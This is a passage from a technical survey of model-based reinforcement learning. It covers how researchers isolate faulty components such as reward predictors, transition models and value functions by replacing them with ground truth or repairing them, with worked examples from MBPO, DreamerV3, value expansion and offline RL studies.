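TD-MPC is a family of agents for continuous control, such as simulated walking. At each step, the planner samples many action sequences, some of them from a learned policy prior, predicts their results with a learned model, and adds a learned value for the final predicted state. The value function usually estimates the return of the policy prior, but the planner chooses the actions the agent takes.

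*TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) traces persistent overestimation of values to this difference. The planner's actions fill the training data, while the value function's targets depend on what the prior would do. If the value function overrates an action that the prior favours and the planner avoids, the agent never takes that action, so the training data never correct the error. The paper addresses this by keeping the learned policy close to the actions in the data.

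Value functions can also underestimate. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares value estimates on Dog Run, a task with a simulated dog. When trained without its planner, TD-MPC2, a later version of TD-MPC, greatly underestimated the values and predicted almost the same value for every episode. The paper explains that the agent had never seen actions that lead to high returns. Training with the planner partly corrected the estimates, because the planner's random samples made the agent try actions that its value function had underrated.

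Checking such an agent by Monte Carlo requires two sets of playouts, one in which the planner chooses the actions and one in which the policy prior acts alone. If the value function's predictions match the prior's returns but are lower than the planner's, the value function may have learned its training target correctly, and retraining it on more of the same data would not close the gap.

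## Replacing or repairing the reward predictor

The reward predictor is hard to replace with ground truth because a planner mostly needs rewards for states generated by the transition model, and the game has provided no rewards for those. Some of them could not occur in the game at all. For states that do occur in the game, the true reward should be easy to obtain because, unlike a value, it does not depend on how the player continues.

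### Two true rewards for one imagined path

In the earlier maze example, a plan that passes through a wall scored 12 points, 3 from the learned rewards and 9 from the learned value at the end, but its true value was 4. Suppose an experimenter keeps the transition model and the value function and replaces only the rewards. The experimenter could apply the game's scoring rule to the imagined states, which contain two pieces of food, so the plan would score 2 + 9 = 11. Alternatively, the experimenter could run the real game alongside the model with the same actions and use the rewards it gives. The real player finds no food, so the plan would score 0 + 9 = 9.

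The reward predictor therefore seems responsible for 1 point of the error if the experimenter applies the rule, and for 3 points if the experimenter runs the game alongside. The extra 2 points come from the transition model, which put the player in the wrong corridor, so only applying the rule isolates the reward predictor's error.

However, the scoring rule applies only to states with recognizable game objects, and a MuZero-style agent's hidden state contains no walls or food. Even an agent that predicts whole screens may produce one with half a piece of food, or with the player inside a wall. The scoring rule doesn't define a reward for such screens, so any reward is consistent with the game. The lemma of Timor and colleagues assumes that an imagined state has a true reward.

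### A correct rule that misleads the planner

*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) shows how much harm this can do in Shooter, a simplified video game in which a spaceship moves along the bottom of the screen and fires at three targets near the top. The agent loses 1 point per shot and gains 10 for a hit, or 20 for a bullseye. The explosion looks different for a bullseye. The transition model predicts each pixel of the next screen from a window of 7 by 5 pixels around it. For some pixels of the target, this window is too small to include the bullet underneath, so the model predicts a malformed explosion.

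Talvitie wrote the game's reward rule as a program that checks for a proper explosion at each of the three positions. The rule is correct for every screen the game can produce, but in an imagined future the explosion is malformed, so the program gives no reward. Suppose a bullet hits the bullseye five steps after the shot. With Talvitie's discount factor of 0.9, the shot is worth −1 + 0.9⁵ × 20, or about 10.8 points, but the planner scores it at −1 and has no reason to fire.

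A more useful reward predictor would give 20 points for the malformed explosion. Ordinary training can't teach it that, because the real game never shows that screen. Talvitie instead runs the model and the game side by side, from the same state and with the same actions, and pairs each screen from the model with the reward that the game paid at that step. He calls the remaining error hallucinated reward error and proves that

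error in predicted return ≤ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ · E|r(sₜ, aₜ) − r̂(ŝₜ, aₜ)|,

where the sum runs over the steps of the rollout and E is the average over rollouts. The bound has no separate coefficient for transition error, since a wrong screen does no harm if it carries the right reward. It holds for deterministic games and for rollouts that choose actions without regard to the state, for example at random.

To test the idea, Talvitie used a planner that runs 50 random rollouts of 20 steps for each action and takes the action with the best average return. He gave it three reward functions in three versions of the game. In one version, a 7-by-7-pixel window lets the transition model become exact. In another, the bullseyes move from side to side, and the model can't determine their direction because its only input is the current screen. The last version has the narrow window. The table covers agents whose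 transition model was also trained on its own earlier predictions.

| Version | Game's own rule | Reward learned from real screens | Reward learned from the model's screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model can be exact | Slightly below planning with a perfect model | Better than the rule | Close to planning with a perfect model |
| Moving bullseyes | Worst of the three | Better than the rule | Best of the three |
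| Narrow window | Fails | Poor | Close to planning with a perfect model |

Agents did better with rewards learned from real screens than with the exact rule because the learned function happened to generalise to malformed explosions. Talvitie calls this a coincidence, and with the narrow window this generalisation was not enough. Agents whose transition model had trained only on real screens failed in the last two versions, although hallucinated reward training still raised them above random play when the bullseyes moved.

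With the narrow window, the agent still fails when the true reward function replaces the reward predictor, but retraining the predictor closes nearly the whole performance gap. The flaw is in the transition model, which can't generate the explosion, but Talvitie could compensate for it by retraining the reward predictor.

### Why MBPO failed on seven control tasks

In other agents, the reward predictor is wrong even about states that do occur. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) found such a fault in Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), a widely used Dyna-style agent. MBPO trains a group of neural networks to predict the next state and the reward, and uses their predictions, mixed with real data, to train a policy and a value function (the critic). Without this synthetic data, MBPO is essentially Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a model-free method.

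MBPO learns faster than SAC on OpenAI Gym, a standard set of simulated control tasks. The DeepMind Control Suite has similar tasks and uses the same physics engine, but Barkley and Fridovich-Keil had found in earlier work that MBPO did no better than an untrained policy on 7 of the 15 tasks they tried there. In these seven tasks, a humanoid must stand, walk or run, a four-legged body must walk or run, or a one-legged hopper must stand or hop. Changing the SAC part of the agent had not fixed the failures, so Barkley and Fridovich-Keil examined the model next.

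A failing agent collects poor data, which makes its model worse and keeps the agent failing. To break this loop, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil trained ordinary SAC agents on the humanoid standing task and gradually fed the stored experience of a successful one to MBPO's networks. The networks now had good data regardless of MBPO's own policy, but they still predicted rewards close to zero. Rewards in these tasks range from 0 to 1, and many in the data were well above zero.

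The networks fit the reward and every number in the state at once, and these targets differ in scale. In a simplified example, suppose a joint's velocity changes by 10 in one step and the reward is 0.5. With squared error, predicting the velocity change 10 per cent too low adds 1 to the loss, while predicting a reward of zero adds only 0.25. Training therefore improves the velocity prediction and neglects the reward prediction.

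In MBPO, 95 per cent of the data that trains the critic is synthetic. Suppose the agent earns a real reward of 0.8 at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, so the state is worth 80. If the synthetic rewards are all 0, the average reward in the data is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, and the critic learns a value of about 4. In practice, some critics settled near zero, and others reached estimates as low as about −10⁸. The critic then gives the policy almost no guidance on how to improve, and the agent doesn't gather the varied experience that might correct its model.

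The repair rescales each target by its running mean and spread. With this change, the error in predicted rewards fell almost to zero and the critic's estimates rose as the agent explored. The policy improved on the humanoid standing task for the first time, but it remained worse than SAC.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then found another fault in MBPO, which predicts the change in the state instead of the next state itself. This is a common choice because most quantities change little from one step to the next. Each network also outputs a variance, which is large when the prediction is uncertain. On the humanoid task, the variance was much larger than on a Gym walking task where MBPO succeeds. Predicting the next state directly reduced the variance sharply. The researchers tested all four combinations of the two choices on the seven failing tasks.

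| | Predict the change in state | Predict the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Original targets | No better than an untrained policy | Close to an untrained policy |
| Rescaled targets | Modest gains, returns still low | Above SAC on five of the seven tasks |

The five successes are all the humanoid and four-legged tasks. With both repairs, MBPO also kept its strong results on six Gym tasks. It still fails on the two hopper tasks, partly because the model's smooth predictions poorly capture a touch sensor whose reading jumps when the foot hits the ground. Without the sensor, the repaired agent matched SAC at standing but not at hopping.

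Discarding doubtful synthetic data did not solve the problem. M2AC and MACURA, two descendants of MBPO, use disagreement between the networks to filter out unreliable predictions, and M2AC also lowers the predicted reward when the networks disagree. Both failed on the humanoid standing task but recovered with the two repairs. One likely reason filtering did not help is that networks trained on the same unbalanced targets can all predict zero reward and so agree.

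### Sparse rewards in Dreamer-style agents

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn a policy and a critic from rollouts imagined in a learned hidden state. The critic learns only from predicted rewards. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) found that DreamerV3's reward predictor often fails to predict rare, large rewards. In one simulated desk task, a robot must push a block into a bin, then push another off the table, then press a button. The predictor did not reliably predict the reward for the second step, and the agent got stuck after the first.

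The usual squared-error loss encourages the predictor to ignore sparse rewards. Suppose the only reward in an episode is 1 point at step 4. Predicting 0 throughout gives an error of 1, while predicting the reward one step late gives an error of 1 at step 4 and another at step 5, for a total of 2. A predictor that can't determine exactly when the reward arrives does better by ignoring it. The exact moment is often invisible, for instance when a block first touches a bin that hides it from the camera.

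DreamSmooth spreads each reward over neighbouring steps before training. If steps 3, 4 and 5 each have a reward of 1/3, predicting 0 throughout gives a total squared error of 3 × 1/9 = 0.33. Predicting the whole pattern one step late gives 2 × 1/9 = 0.22, so a slightly late prediction is now better than ignoring the reward. Smoothing clearly improved DreamerV3 on the desk task, on turning a cube with a robot hand, and on moving rocks into a truck with a wheel loader. It made little difference where rewards were already easy to predict.

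Lee and colleagues also tried simpler repairs on the desk task. Training the predictor on more sequences with large rewards helped, but the agent learned more slowly than with smoothing. Enlarging the reward network from four layers of 768 units to as many as six layers of 1,280 made almost no difference. The problem was therefore mainly the training target, and only partly the amount of relevant data.

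In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with 22 achievements that each give a reward once, smoothing improved the prediction of 15 of the 19 achievements that the agents ever reached. But the agents scored lower with the two kinds of smoothing that spread rewards both backwards and forwards in time. Lee and colleagues suspected that this was because the predictor had learned to predict rewards that never came. They tested versions that spread each reward in one direction only. Spreading it over later steps worked best, followed by spreading it both ways. Spreading it over earlier steps, which requires predicting rewards before they arrive, was worst.

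Random errors are less dangerous than errors that go mostly in one direction. Timor and colleagues studied REINFORCE, a method that makes actions more likely when high returns follow them. If the reward noise averages zero, the updates remain correct on average, and the extra variance shrinks as the number of imagined rollouts grows. The errors in MBPO and DreamerV3 mostly go in one direction, so more rollouts would not average them out.

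Lee and colleagues did not run DreamerV3 with true rewards in place of predicted ones. An experimenter could do this by resetting the simulator to the real state where an imagined rollout begins, taking the same actions, and giving the critic the simulator's rewards. As in the maze, this would also correct some of the transition model's errors. *Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has a related design, in which parts of the agent use extra sensors during training that the final policy lacks. Replacing any of these parts with a version that has only the ordinary sensors lowered performance. In a task where a hand turns a cube without seeing it, the paper attributes the benefit of the critic's extra sensors to knowing the cube's position, which makes the reward easier to estimate. The extra sensors improve the inputs to the learned parts but do not supply the true reward.

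### Repair and replacement as evidence

Repairing a component usually changes more than replacing it with ground truth does. MBPO predicts states and rewards with the same networks, so rescaling the targets also changes how the networks learn the states, and a higher return doesn't prove that the reward predictor was at fault. The stronger evidence is that the predicted rewards became accurate on identical data, and that the critic's estimates then rose along with the return in the running agent. DreamSmooth's evidence has a similar weakness, because the method improves the predictions but also changes the reward the agent learns from. Rewards that arrive a little early may be easier to learn from even when the predictor is perfect.

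MBPO would suit a true replacement of the reward predictor, because Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's version imagines only one step from each stored real state. The simulator could supply the reward for that state and the imagined action, since the starting state is always possible. They did not report this test. The predicted states would still have inflated variance, so replacing the reward predictor might help no more than rescaling alone. Such a small gain would make the reward predictor look nearly harmless, although MBPO also fails when the reward predictor is the only part left unrepaired.

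A part may still be at fault when repairing it doesn't help. A researcher who had only enlarged DreamerV3's reward network would have seen no improvement and might have concluded that the reward predictor was not at fault, but smoothing later showed that it was a bottleneck. A successful repair shows that changing the part can help, but the original flaw may be elsewhere, as in Shooter. Replacing the part with ground truth avoids the question of whether the repair was good enough, provided that ground truth exists for the states the agent imagines.

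### Looking at the plans that the agent rejected

Researchers can also look for the cause of a single bad decision without changing any component. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, trained an agent to collect apples in a simulated arena while avoiding hazards such as the edge of a platform. Its transition model, trained on data from people exploring the arena, predicts what the agent will see. Its reward predictor was trained on feedback from people who watched videos generated by the transition model and drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. The planner samples 128 random action sequences of 100 steps each, picks the one with the highest predicted return, takes its first 50 actions and plans again.

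In one episode, an apple was in view but the agent turned round and went the other way. At least one of the action sequences that the planner had sampled and rejected went to the apple, but the reward predictor did not respond to it. The failure was therefore not caused by the search never trying the right actions.

Rahtz and colleagues also used interactive probing. They started the learned simulator from the state where the real agent had failed, steered it by keyboard, and watched a graph of the predicted reward. If an agent stops just short of an apple, they can walk it the last few steps. A predicted reward that doesn't rise as the apple gets closer points to the reward predictor, while a picture that dissolves into a jumble of colours points to the transition model. Neither technique needs the real environment to supply a substitute for a learned component, but each explains only one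 decision at a time and doesn't measure how much the fault reduces return.

The reward predictor rarely ignored a clearly visible apple. More often, the predicted reward fluctuated because apples appeared and disappeared in the predicted images, or it failed to rise steadily as the agent approached an apple. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that the transition model's poor images caused most of these mistakes, though they say inconsistent human feedback could also have contributed. The agent's performance stopped improving after about 250 of the 700 reward curves, which fits their suspicion about the transition model.

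If the reward predictor responds poorly to a real picture of the same apple, that does not settle whether it was at fault in the original decision. The predictor was trained only on predicted pictures, much as Talvitie recommends, so the poor response could come from a substitution-induced shift, in which the real picture differs from the training data.

The agent also exploited a reward that the researchers had written by hand. People's curves rewarded being near an apple, so the researchers added a bonus to make the agent eat it. Their program gave 100 points when the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it would when an apple disappeared. The agent sometimes earned the bonus by approaching an apple, turning sharply away, then looking back and repeating this. The program worked as specified, so checking it against the specification would have revealed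 no error.

### New goals and new scenes

Reward predictors often generalise poorly when the task or scene changes. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) reports that the prediction error of reward models trained on labelled examples rose by 138 per cent in new domains. Its alternative turns each observation into a structured description and uses the similarity between that description and the goal as the reward. Agents that planned with this reward succeeded more often than agents that acted without planning, by about 22 percentage points in one set of household tasks and 12 in a set of science tasks. These gains reflect the combined effects of the reward, a world model and a planner.

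*RoboScape-R* (2025) compares four sources of reward for a robot arm, including the simulator's own rule. In a scene unlike the training scenes, the rule and a reward derived from a world model both tracked a successful attempt well, while a reward module that had not trained on the new scene gave meaningless values. Of the policies trained with each reward, only the one that used the world model's reward succeeded in the new scene. The policy trained with the simulator's rule sometimes failed to lower the gripper or put the object down. The rule is the true reward in this experiment, so training with a correct reward did not guarantee a policy that transfers. The comparison of policies rests on a few illustrated cases, which are weaker evidence than a success rate.

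A new goal can also expose a faulty transition model. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) changed the goals in several widely used environments and found consistent failures across different kinds of world model. In Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, the predictions changed too little when the action changed in regions where the training data were biased. The researchers conclude that the model had learned shortcuts instead of reusable dynamics. Replacing the reward predictor would not fix that problem. In Meta-World, where Anand and colleagues also found weak transfer to new tasks, a low score on a new goal could therefore come from either the reward predictor or the transition model.

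Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, designed an agent whose reward is easier to replace. Its hidden state contains a set of explicit symbols, and the reward predictor may use only those. An experimenter can therefore write a new reward function over the same symbols and apply it directly to imagined states, without collecting new experience. The paper reports that the agent transfers to new rewards better than purely neural models do. The new function gives every imagined state a well-defined reward, but that reward is only as accurate as the symbols the transition model predicts.

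## Using the true dynamics throughout training in Dyna-style agents

A Dyna-style agent uses its transition model only while it learns, so the true dynamics have to replace the model throughout training. The experiment then compares two separately trained agents, whereas a test-time swap tests the same agent with and without the replacement.

The differences build up in a loop. True transitions change the imagined data, which change the value function and the policy. The new policy visits other parts of the real environment, and the states it finds there become starting points for more imagined data. Suppose a Minipacman agent's model has wrongly learned that a wall is open. The agent might keep running into the wall, while an agent with the true dynamics finds the food in the next corridor early and trains on it thousands of times. If the second agent scores higher, the gain includes everything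 it learned after that first difference. The experiment therefore measures how much model error lowers a learning algorithm's performance, and can't explain why a particular trained agent fails in a particular maze.

Replacing the learned model with the true dynamics also leaves in place settings chosen for an imperfect model. Many agents imagine only a few steps at a time because model errors accumulate in longer rollouts, and this limit remains unless the experimenter changes it.

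### Value expansion with a physics simulator as the model

The original Dyna loop treats imagined transitions as extra experience. Value expansion uses the model to compute a better learning target for each real transition. SAC, the model-free method inside MBPO, moves its value estimate towards the real reward plus the critic's discounted estimate for the next state. Value expansion first imagines H more steps under the current policy and consults the critic only at the end. Leaving out SAC's bonus for varied actions, the estimate for the next state becomes

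r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_{H−1} + γᴴ V(s_H),

where the rewards and the final state s_H come from the model. With H = 0, the agent is ordinary SAC.

Suppose every reward is 1 and γ is 0.99, so the true value is 100, but the critic estimates 50 everywhere. The ordinary target is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. Adding five imagined steps raises it to 52.9, and adding thirty raises it to 63.4, so an accurate model should speed up learning, and longer rollouts should speed it up more. An inaccurate model supplies wrong rewards and a wrong final state. Value expansion has had disappointing results, and the usual explanation is that these errors compound.

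Palenicek, Lutter and Peters (2022), in *Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion*, tested that explanation by replacing the learned model, which predicted both next states and rewards, with the simulator itself. A run with a million updates, 256 transitions per update and ten imagined steps from each transition would need 2.56 billion simulator steps. So they used BRAX, a physics simulator that runs thousands of environments in parallel on a graphics processor, alongside the agent's networks.

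The five tasks were balancing a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a cart, and moving a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a half-cheetah. The agents imagined rollouts of 1 to 30 steps, with five training runs per setting. With the true dynamics, longer rollouts generally made learning faster, but the gains flattened after 5 or 10 steps, and the walker and half-cheetah did slightly worse at 30. With the learned model, long rollouts badly damaged learning on the hopper and the half-cheetah, and at 30 steps the agent could not solve the half-cheetah task. Palenicek and colleagues concluded that more accurate models would let agents using value expansion reach a given score with less real experience.

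A year later, Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2023) drew almost the opposite conclusion in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which repeated the comparison on the same tasks with nine runs per setting. Agents with learned models did nearly as well as those with the true dynamics at the same rollout length, and almost all of the SAC variants performed best with five imagined steps or fewer. The results with learned models changed most from the earlier study. One possible reason is better model training in the later study. If so, the value of an oracle depends on how good the learned model already is.

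Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2024), in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods*, pooled results across tasks by scaling the scores on each task to plain SAC's best score. When they used value expansion to improve the critic's targets, the true dynamics raised final scores by up to about 20 per cent over both SAC and the learned model. When they used it to improve the policy directly, the true dynamics didn't raise final scores, and agents with the learned model learned slightly faster. They also tested deep Q-learning on miniature versions of four Atari games, where imagining up to ten steps with the true dynamics brought no benefit.

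Retrace, which uses no model, roughly matched value expansion with a learned model and ran up to 15 times faster at five steps. It computes multi-step targets from stored sequences of real experience, and gives less weight to sequences that the current policy would be unlikely to produce.

### Looking for the real limit

Palenicek and colleagues then looked for other reasons why longer accurate rollouts stop helping. At 25 points in a SAC training run, they compared the targets from different rollout lengths with returns measured by running the agent for another 300 steps. Longer rollouts matched the spread of the true returns better, but the average target hardly changed, because the critic was already accurate on average. This left a good model much less to correct than in the example above, where the critic was off by half.

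The targets became far noisier as rollouts got longer. To see whether this noise cancelled the benefit of longer rollouts, the researchers repeated the experiments with DDPG, an agent whose policy always picks the same action in a given state, so neither the policy nor the simulator adds randomness. The gains flattened in the same way. Averaging 30 imagined rollouts for each of SAC's critic targets made no difference, nor did changing the discount factor on the pendulum task.

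When value expansion improves the policy directly, the agent has to compute how a small change in the policy would alter the reward many steps later. These gradients can explode, and the true dynamics can make this happen at shorter rollout lengths. On the half-cheetah, the gradients exploded from 3 steps with the true dynamics and from 20 steps with the learned model. A foot hitting the ground changes the real motion abruptly, and the learned networks probably smooth this out.

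These experiments are good evidence that compounding model error is not what limits value expansion on these tasks, although the researchers did not find what does. They also say that a poor model can still do harm; they compared only a fairly good model with a perfect one. All the agents were tested on the tasks they trained on, so the results don't show how much the true dynamics would help on new tasks.

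Saleh, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Should Models Be Accurate?* that an agent can sometimes learn correct values in fewer imagined steps from an inaccurate model than from the true dynamics. For example, if ten states have the same value and the same outcomes, an agent can correct all ten values with one imagined step in a model that merges the states, but needs ten steps with the true dynamics.

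They also trained a model to be useful instead of accurate, on a grid of 18 squares where the reward moves every 300 episodes. They trained it to improve how well the agent's values predicted real experience after the agent had learned from the model's output. The agent learned more accurate values with this model than by replaying only the real transitions that stay valid when the reward moves. No agent in the comparison had a perfect model that included the current reward, and the task was to estimate values, not to choose actions.

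### Offline agents that collapse with a perfect model

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that it can be badly wrong to assume a perfect model helps agents that add imagined transitions to their training data, when those agents learn from a fixed set of recordings. Palenicek and colleagues left out agents that train on imagined transitions because they thought the benefit was obvious, since imagined data from an exact model would be as good as real data.

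Agents of this kind follow the basic procedure of MBPO, but use recordings in place of their own experience. The current policy starts from recorded states and acts in the model for a few steps (often 1 or 5) at a time. This alone performs poorly, which researchers had blamed on errors in the model. Methods such as MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE therefore subtract a penalty from the reward where the model is uncertain, usually measured by how much the networks' predictions differ.

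Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and changed nothing else. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so every penalty became zero and all the methods reduced to the same procedure. The table compares this procedure with MOBILE, the strongest earlier method. The tasks come from D4RL, a standard set of recordings. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. "Medium" recordings come from a partly trained policy, "mixed" ones were made while such a policy was being trained, and "medium-expert" ones come from both a partly trained policy and an expert.

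| Task | Recordings | Learned model, with penalty | True dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | Medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| Half-cheetah | Mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| Half-cheetah | Medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper | Medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | Mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper | Medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker | Medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker | Mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker | Medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

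Each score is an average over six training runs. On five of the nine sets the score collapsed to less than a fifth of its earlier level. It fell by 22 and 31 per cent on two others and barely changed on the remaining two, so the paper's statement that existing methods "completely fail" is too strong for the half-cheetah. (The paper gives the same average and the same spread for two of the half-cheetah results, which may be a copying slip.)

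The recovered gap would be strongly negative here, but that wouldn't show that accurate dynamics harm the agent, because the swap removed the model's errors and also switched off the penalty. Sims and colleagues argue that the penalty had been correcting a different fault.

### Learning from states that never get an update

The fault comes from cutting the imagined rollouts short. Suppose the agent starts from a recorded state A and imagines three steps, through B and C to D, and no policy could reach D from any recorded state in fewer than three steps. The rollout adds the transitions A to B, B to C, and C to D to the training data. Each update changes the value of the first state in a transition, using the value of the second as part of the target. The value of D therefore affects the value of C, but no transition in the data starts at D, so no update uses a reward to correct the value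 of D. Sims and colleagues call D an edge-of-reach state.

Suppose D is truly worth 5, but the untrained critic estimates 50. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the update sets C's value to 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. Later updates carry the error back to B, which rises to 51.0, and to A, which rises to 51.5. The policy learns to prefer actions that lead to D. An ordinary agent would then reach D, continue past it, find little reward and lower its estimate. Here the rollout always ends at D, so the agent never learns that D is poor, however often it goes there.

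If the agent stored a separate value for every state, the damage would stop here. In a neural network, raising the estimate for C usually raises the estimates for similar states, including D. If every increase at C raised D by 1.02 times as much (an invented figure), the next target for C would rise by 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098 times the previous increase, and after a thousand rounds the increases would be about 17,000 times as large. In the experiments, the basic procedure's estimates passed 10¹⁰ on the walker task.

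A state that ends some rollouts is harmless if other rollouts reach it earlier and continue from it. The problem is therefore worse when rollouts are short and the recordings cover little of the environment, and it can occur even when the model is accurate.

### Evidence for the explanation, and a remedy

The researchers first checked whether errors in the learned model could have produced such large values. A constant reward of r per step is worth 100r when γ is 0.99, so a value of 10¹⁰ would need imagined rewards of about 10⁸ per step. Agents collected ordinary rewards in the learned model. On the walker's medium-expert data, for example, they averaged 3.96, the same as under the true dynamics, so huge predicted rewards were not the cause.

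Sims and colleagues then built a small world in which they could correct the suspected values directly. The agent starts in a 4-by-4 square on a plane, and each action is added to its position. The rollouts use the true dynamics but stop after 10 steps, while a full episode lasts 30. Performance improved for about 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to head for places the agent had never visited, and after about 160 rounds it reached edge-of-reach states and collapsed. The final policy ignored the reward. When they supplied the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4 per cent of the states in training, the agent learned the task.

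That experiment replaces a small part of the value function with an oracle, and identifies the cause much more directly than replacing the dynamics did. They could not do the same in the D4RL tasks, where their evidence is that the values exploded, the rewards were ordinary, and their remedy worked.

The remedy, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), trains a group of at least ten value functions and uses the lowest of their estimates in every target:

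Qₙ(s, a) ← r + γ · min over i of Qᵢ(s′, π(s′)).

The functions tend to agree at states that updates have trained and disagree elsewhere, so taking the minimum lowers the values of edge-of-reach states. With the true dynamics, RAVL scored between 76 and 109 on all nine sets of recordings. With the learned model, it scored between 75 and 116 and came close to MOBILE on most sets. Sims and colleagues retuned one of RAVL's settings for the true dynamics, which may have raised its scores a little, but the gap between 101 and 7 on the walker's medium data is far too large to be explained by retuning.

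They also conclude that the penalties in earlier methods work mostly by accident, because uncertainty about the dynamics tends to be high far from the recordings, where edge-of-reach states also lie. The evidence for this is weaker, with correlations of 0.27, 0.43 and 0.49 between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value functions on three sets of recordings. They acknowledge that learned models are unusually accurate on these benchmarks and that other tasks may have both problems. On tasks with camera images, RAVL did better when they kept the usual penalty.

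Model error was therefore not the main reason the basic procedure failed on these benchmarks. Better models would still help an agent that used them for longer rollouts. With a perfect model there is no reason to stop after five steps, and an agent trained on full-length rollouts would learn as if it had the real environment. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) pursues longer rollouts. It accepts the edge-of-reach diagnosis but notes that RAVL still depends on short rollouts. Earlier methods used the model's uncertainty to keep rollouts short, while this one uses it to keep the longest rollouts that are still reliable.

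The agents in Palenicek and colleagues' experiments also used the critic's estimates at the end of short rollouts without collapsing. They were still collecting real experience, so if the critic overrated a state, they could visit it and learn that the estimate was too high.

### Accurate simulators that did not teach a robot to walk

In the two preceding studies, the researchers had the true dynamics. Robot builders usually don't, so they judge a learned model by how well it predicts recordings held out from training. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, tested whether this accuracy is a good guide to the quality of the policies trained in the model. The study used the Robotic World Model, a published network that predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Policies learn to walk entirely inside the network, which simulates 100 steps, or two seconds,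 per policy update.

Singh rebuilt the network from the published code and trained it on the one recording that its developers had released, 200 seconds of simulated trotting. The experiment swaps a single component, replacing one learned simulator with another while keeping the method for training policies the same. Singh tested the policies in a physics model he built with MuJoCo, a standard physics engine, and did not use a real robot. To check the physics model, he ran the developers' own policy in it, and the policy fell in 1 of 80 episodes.

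A policy trained in the developers' released simulator fell in 10 per cent of episodes, while policies trained in three rebuilt simulators fell in every episode. Yet the rebuilt simulators were accurate on recordings that Singh had held back, and the policies earned higher returns inside them (3.79 to 5.13, against 2.07). The recording contains no falls, so the part of the network that predicts the end of an episode had no example to learn from, and the rebuilt simulators predicted a fall in at most 0.2 per cent of episodes. The failing policies also reached states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the developers' policy.

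Singh describes this as model exploitation, in which the policy finds states where the simulator's errors favour it. On that reading, model error did cause the falls, but at states absent from the recordings, so accuracy on recordings could not reveal it. The lack of falls is probably only part of the explanation, because the released simulator was no better at predicting falls. It missed all eight real falls on which Singh tested it, yet still produced policies that walked.

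Training on broader data did not solve the problem. Singh generated 6 million transitions in the physics model. A quarter came from the earlier policies, many of which fell, and others were generated with heavy noise or random movements. The table below compares two simulators trained on these data with the released one. The errors were measured on physics data that none of the simulators had trained on, and are averaged over the 45 numbers that describe the robot, each scaled by its usual spread. The last column shows how often the developers' policy fell when Singh ran it inside each simulator.

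| Simulator | Error at 1 step | 8 steps | 100 steps | 368 steps | Imagined falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 0.122 | 0.149 | 0.354 | 0.718 | 0% |
| 6 million transitions | 0.101 | 0.152 | 0.393 | 5.878 | 23% |
| The same, trained twice as long | 0.087 | 0.124 | 0.280 | 1.616 | 39% |

The simulator in the bottom row predicts the physics better than the released one for at least the first two seconds, yet a policy that walks well in the physics model often falls in this simulator. Singh trained policies in the simulator in the middle row, but none walked, because they learned to end each imagined episode after a single step.

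The reason was again a penalty for disagreement between networks. The simulators that Singh trained from scratch disagreed more than the released one, and with the same penalty weight, the penalty for walking exceeded the reward. The penalty became too large here when the model changed, whereas in the experiments of Sims and colleagues it vanished when the model became perfect. In both cases, a setting that suited one model failed with another, and anyone looking only at the score would have blamed the dynamics. Singh also found that the training of these simulators scaled the robot's measurements incorrectly and was too short, so they are not a fair test of what can be achieved with 6 million transitions.

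To avoid those mistakes, Singh trained the released simulator a little further on data from the physics model, saving 18 copies along the way. Singh then trained two or three policies in each copy and scored them on how well they followed walking commands. On this measure, the developers' policy scores 0.94 and standing still scores 0.07. The earlier measure, training reward, had placed two policies that never moved in third and fourth place out of nine. All 18 copies predicted the physics better than the released simulator at 1 and 8 steps, but in 13 of them most of the policies scored below 0.15. Twenty training steps at the original learning rate were enough to cause this.

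However, 16 of the 18 copies were less accurate than the released simulator at 100 steps, and 16 were less accurate at 368 steps. So the extra training improved short predictions but mostly made long ones worse, and policies train on 100-step rollouts. Even so, a simulator's error at 100 steps did not reliably predict whether it produced a walking policy (rank correlation 0.16, confidence interval −0.34 to 0.65).

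Running the developers' policy inside each simulator gave a much better ranking. The rank correlation with the walking scores was 0.84 for how much the networks disagreed during these runs and 0.79 for how well the policy followed its commands. These were secondary tests on 19 simulators that all descend from one original, so the two measures may mainly reflect how far each simulator had moved from it. The check also requires a policy that already walks, which a team building its first simulator may not have.

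## Retraining one component on shifted data

When researchers have no ground-truth component to substitute, they can look for the faulty one by retraining the agent's components one at a time on data from the new conditions. After each retraining, they check whether updating that component alone restores performance.

### The protocol

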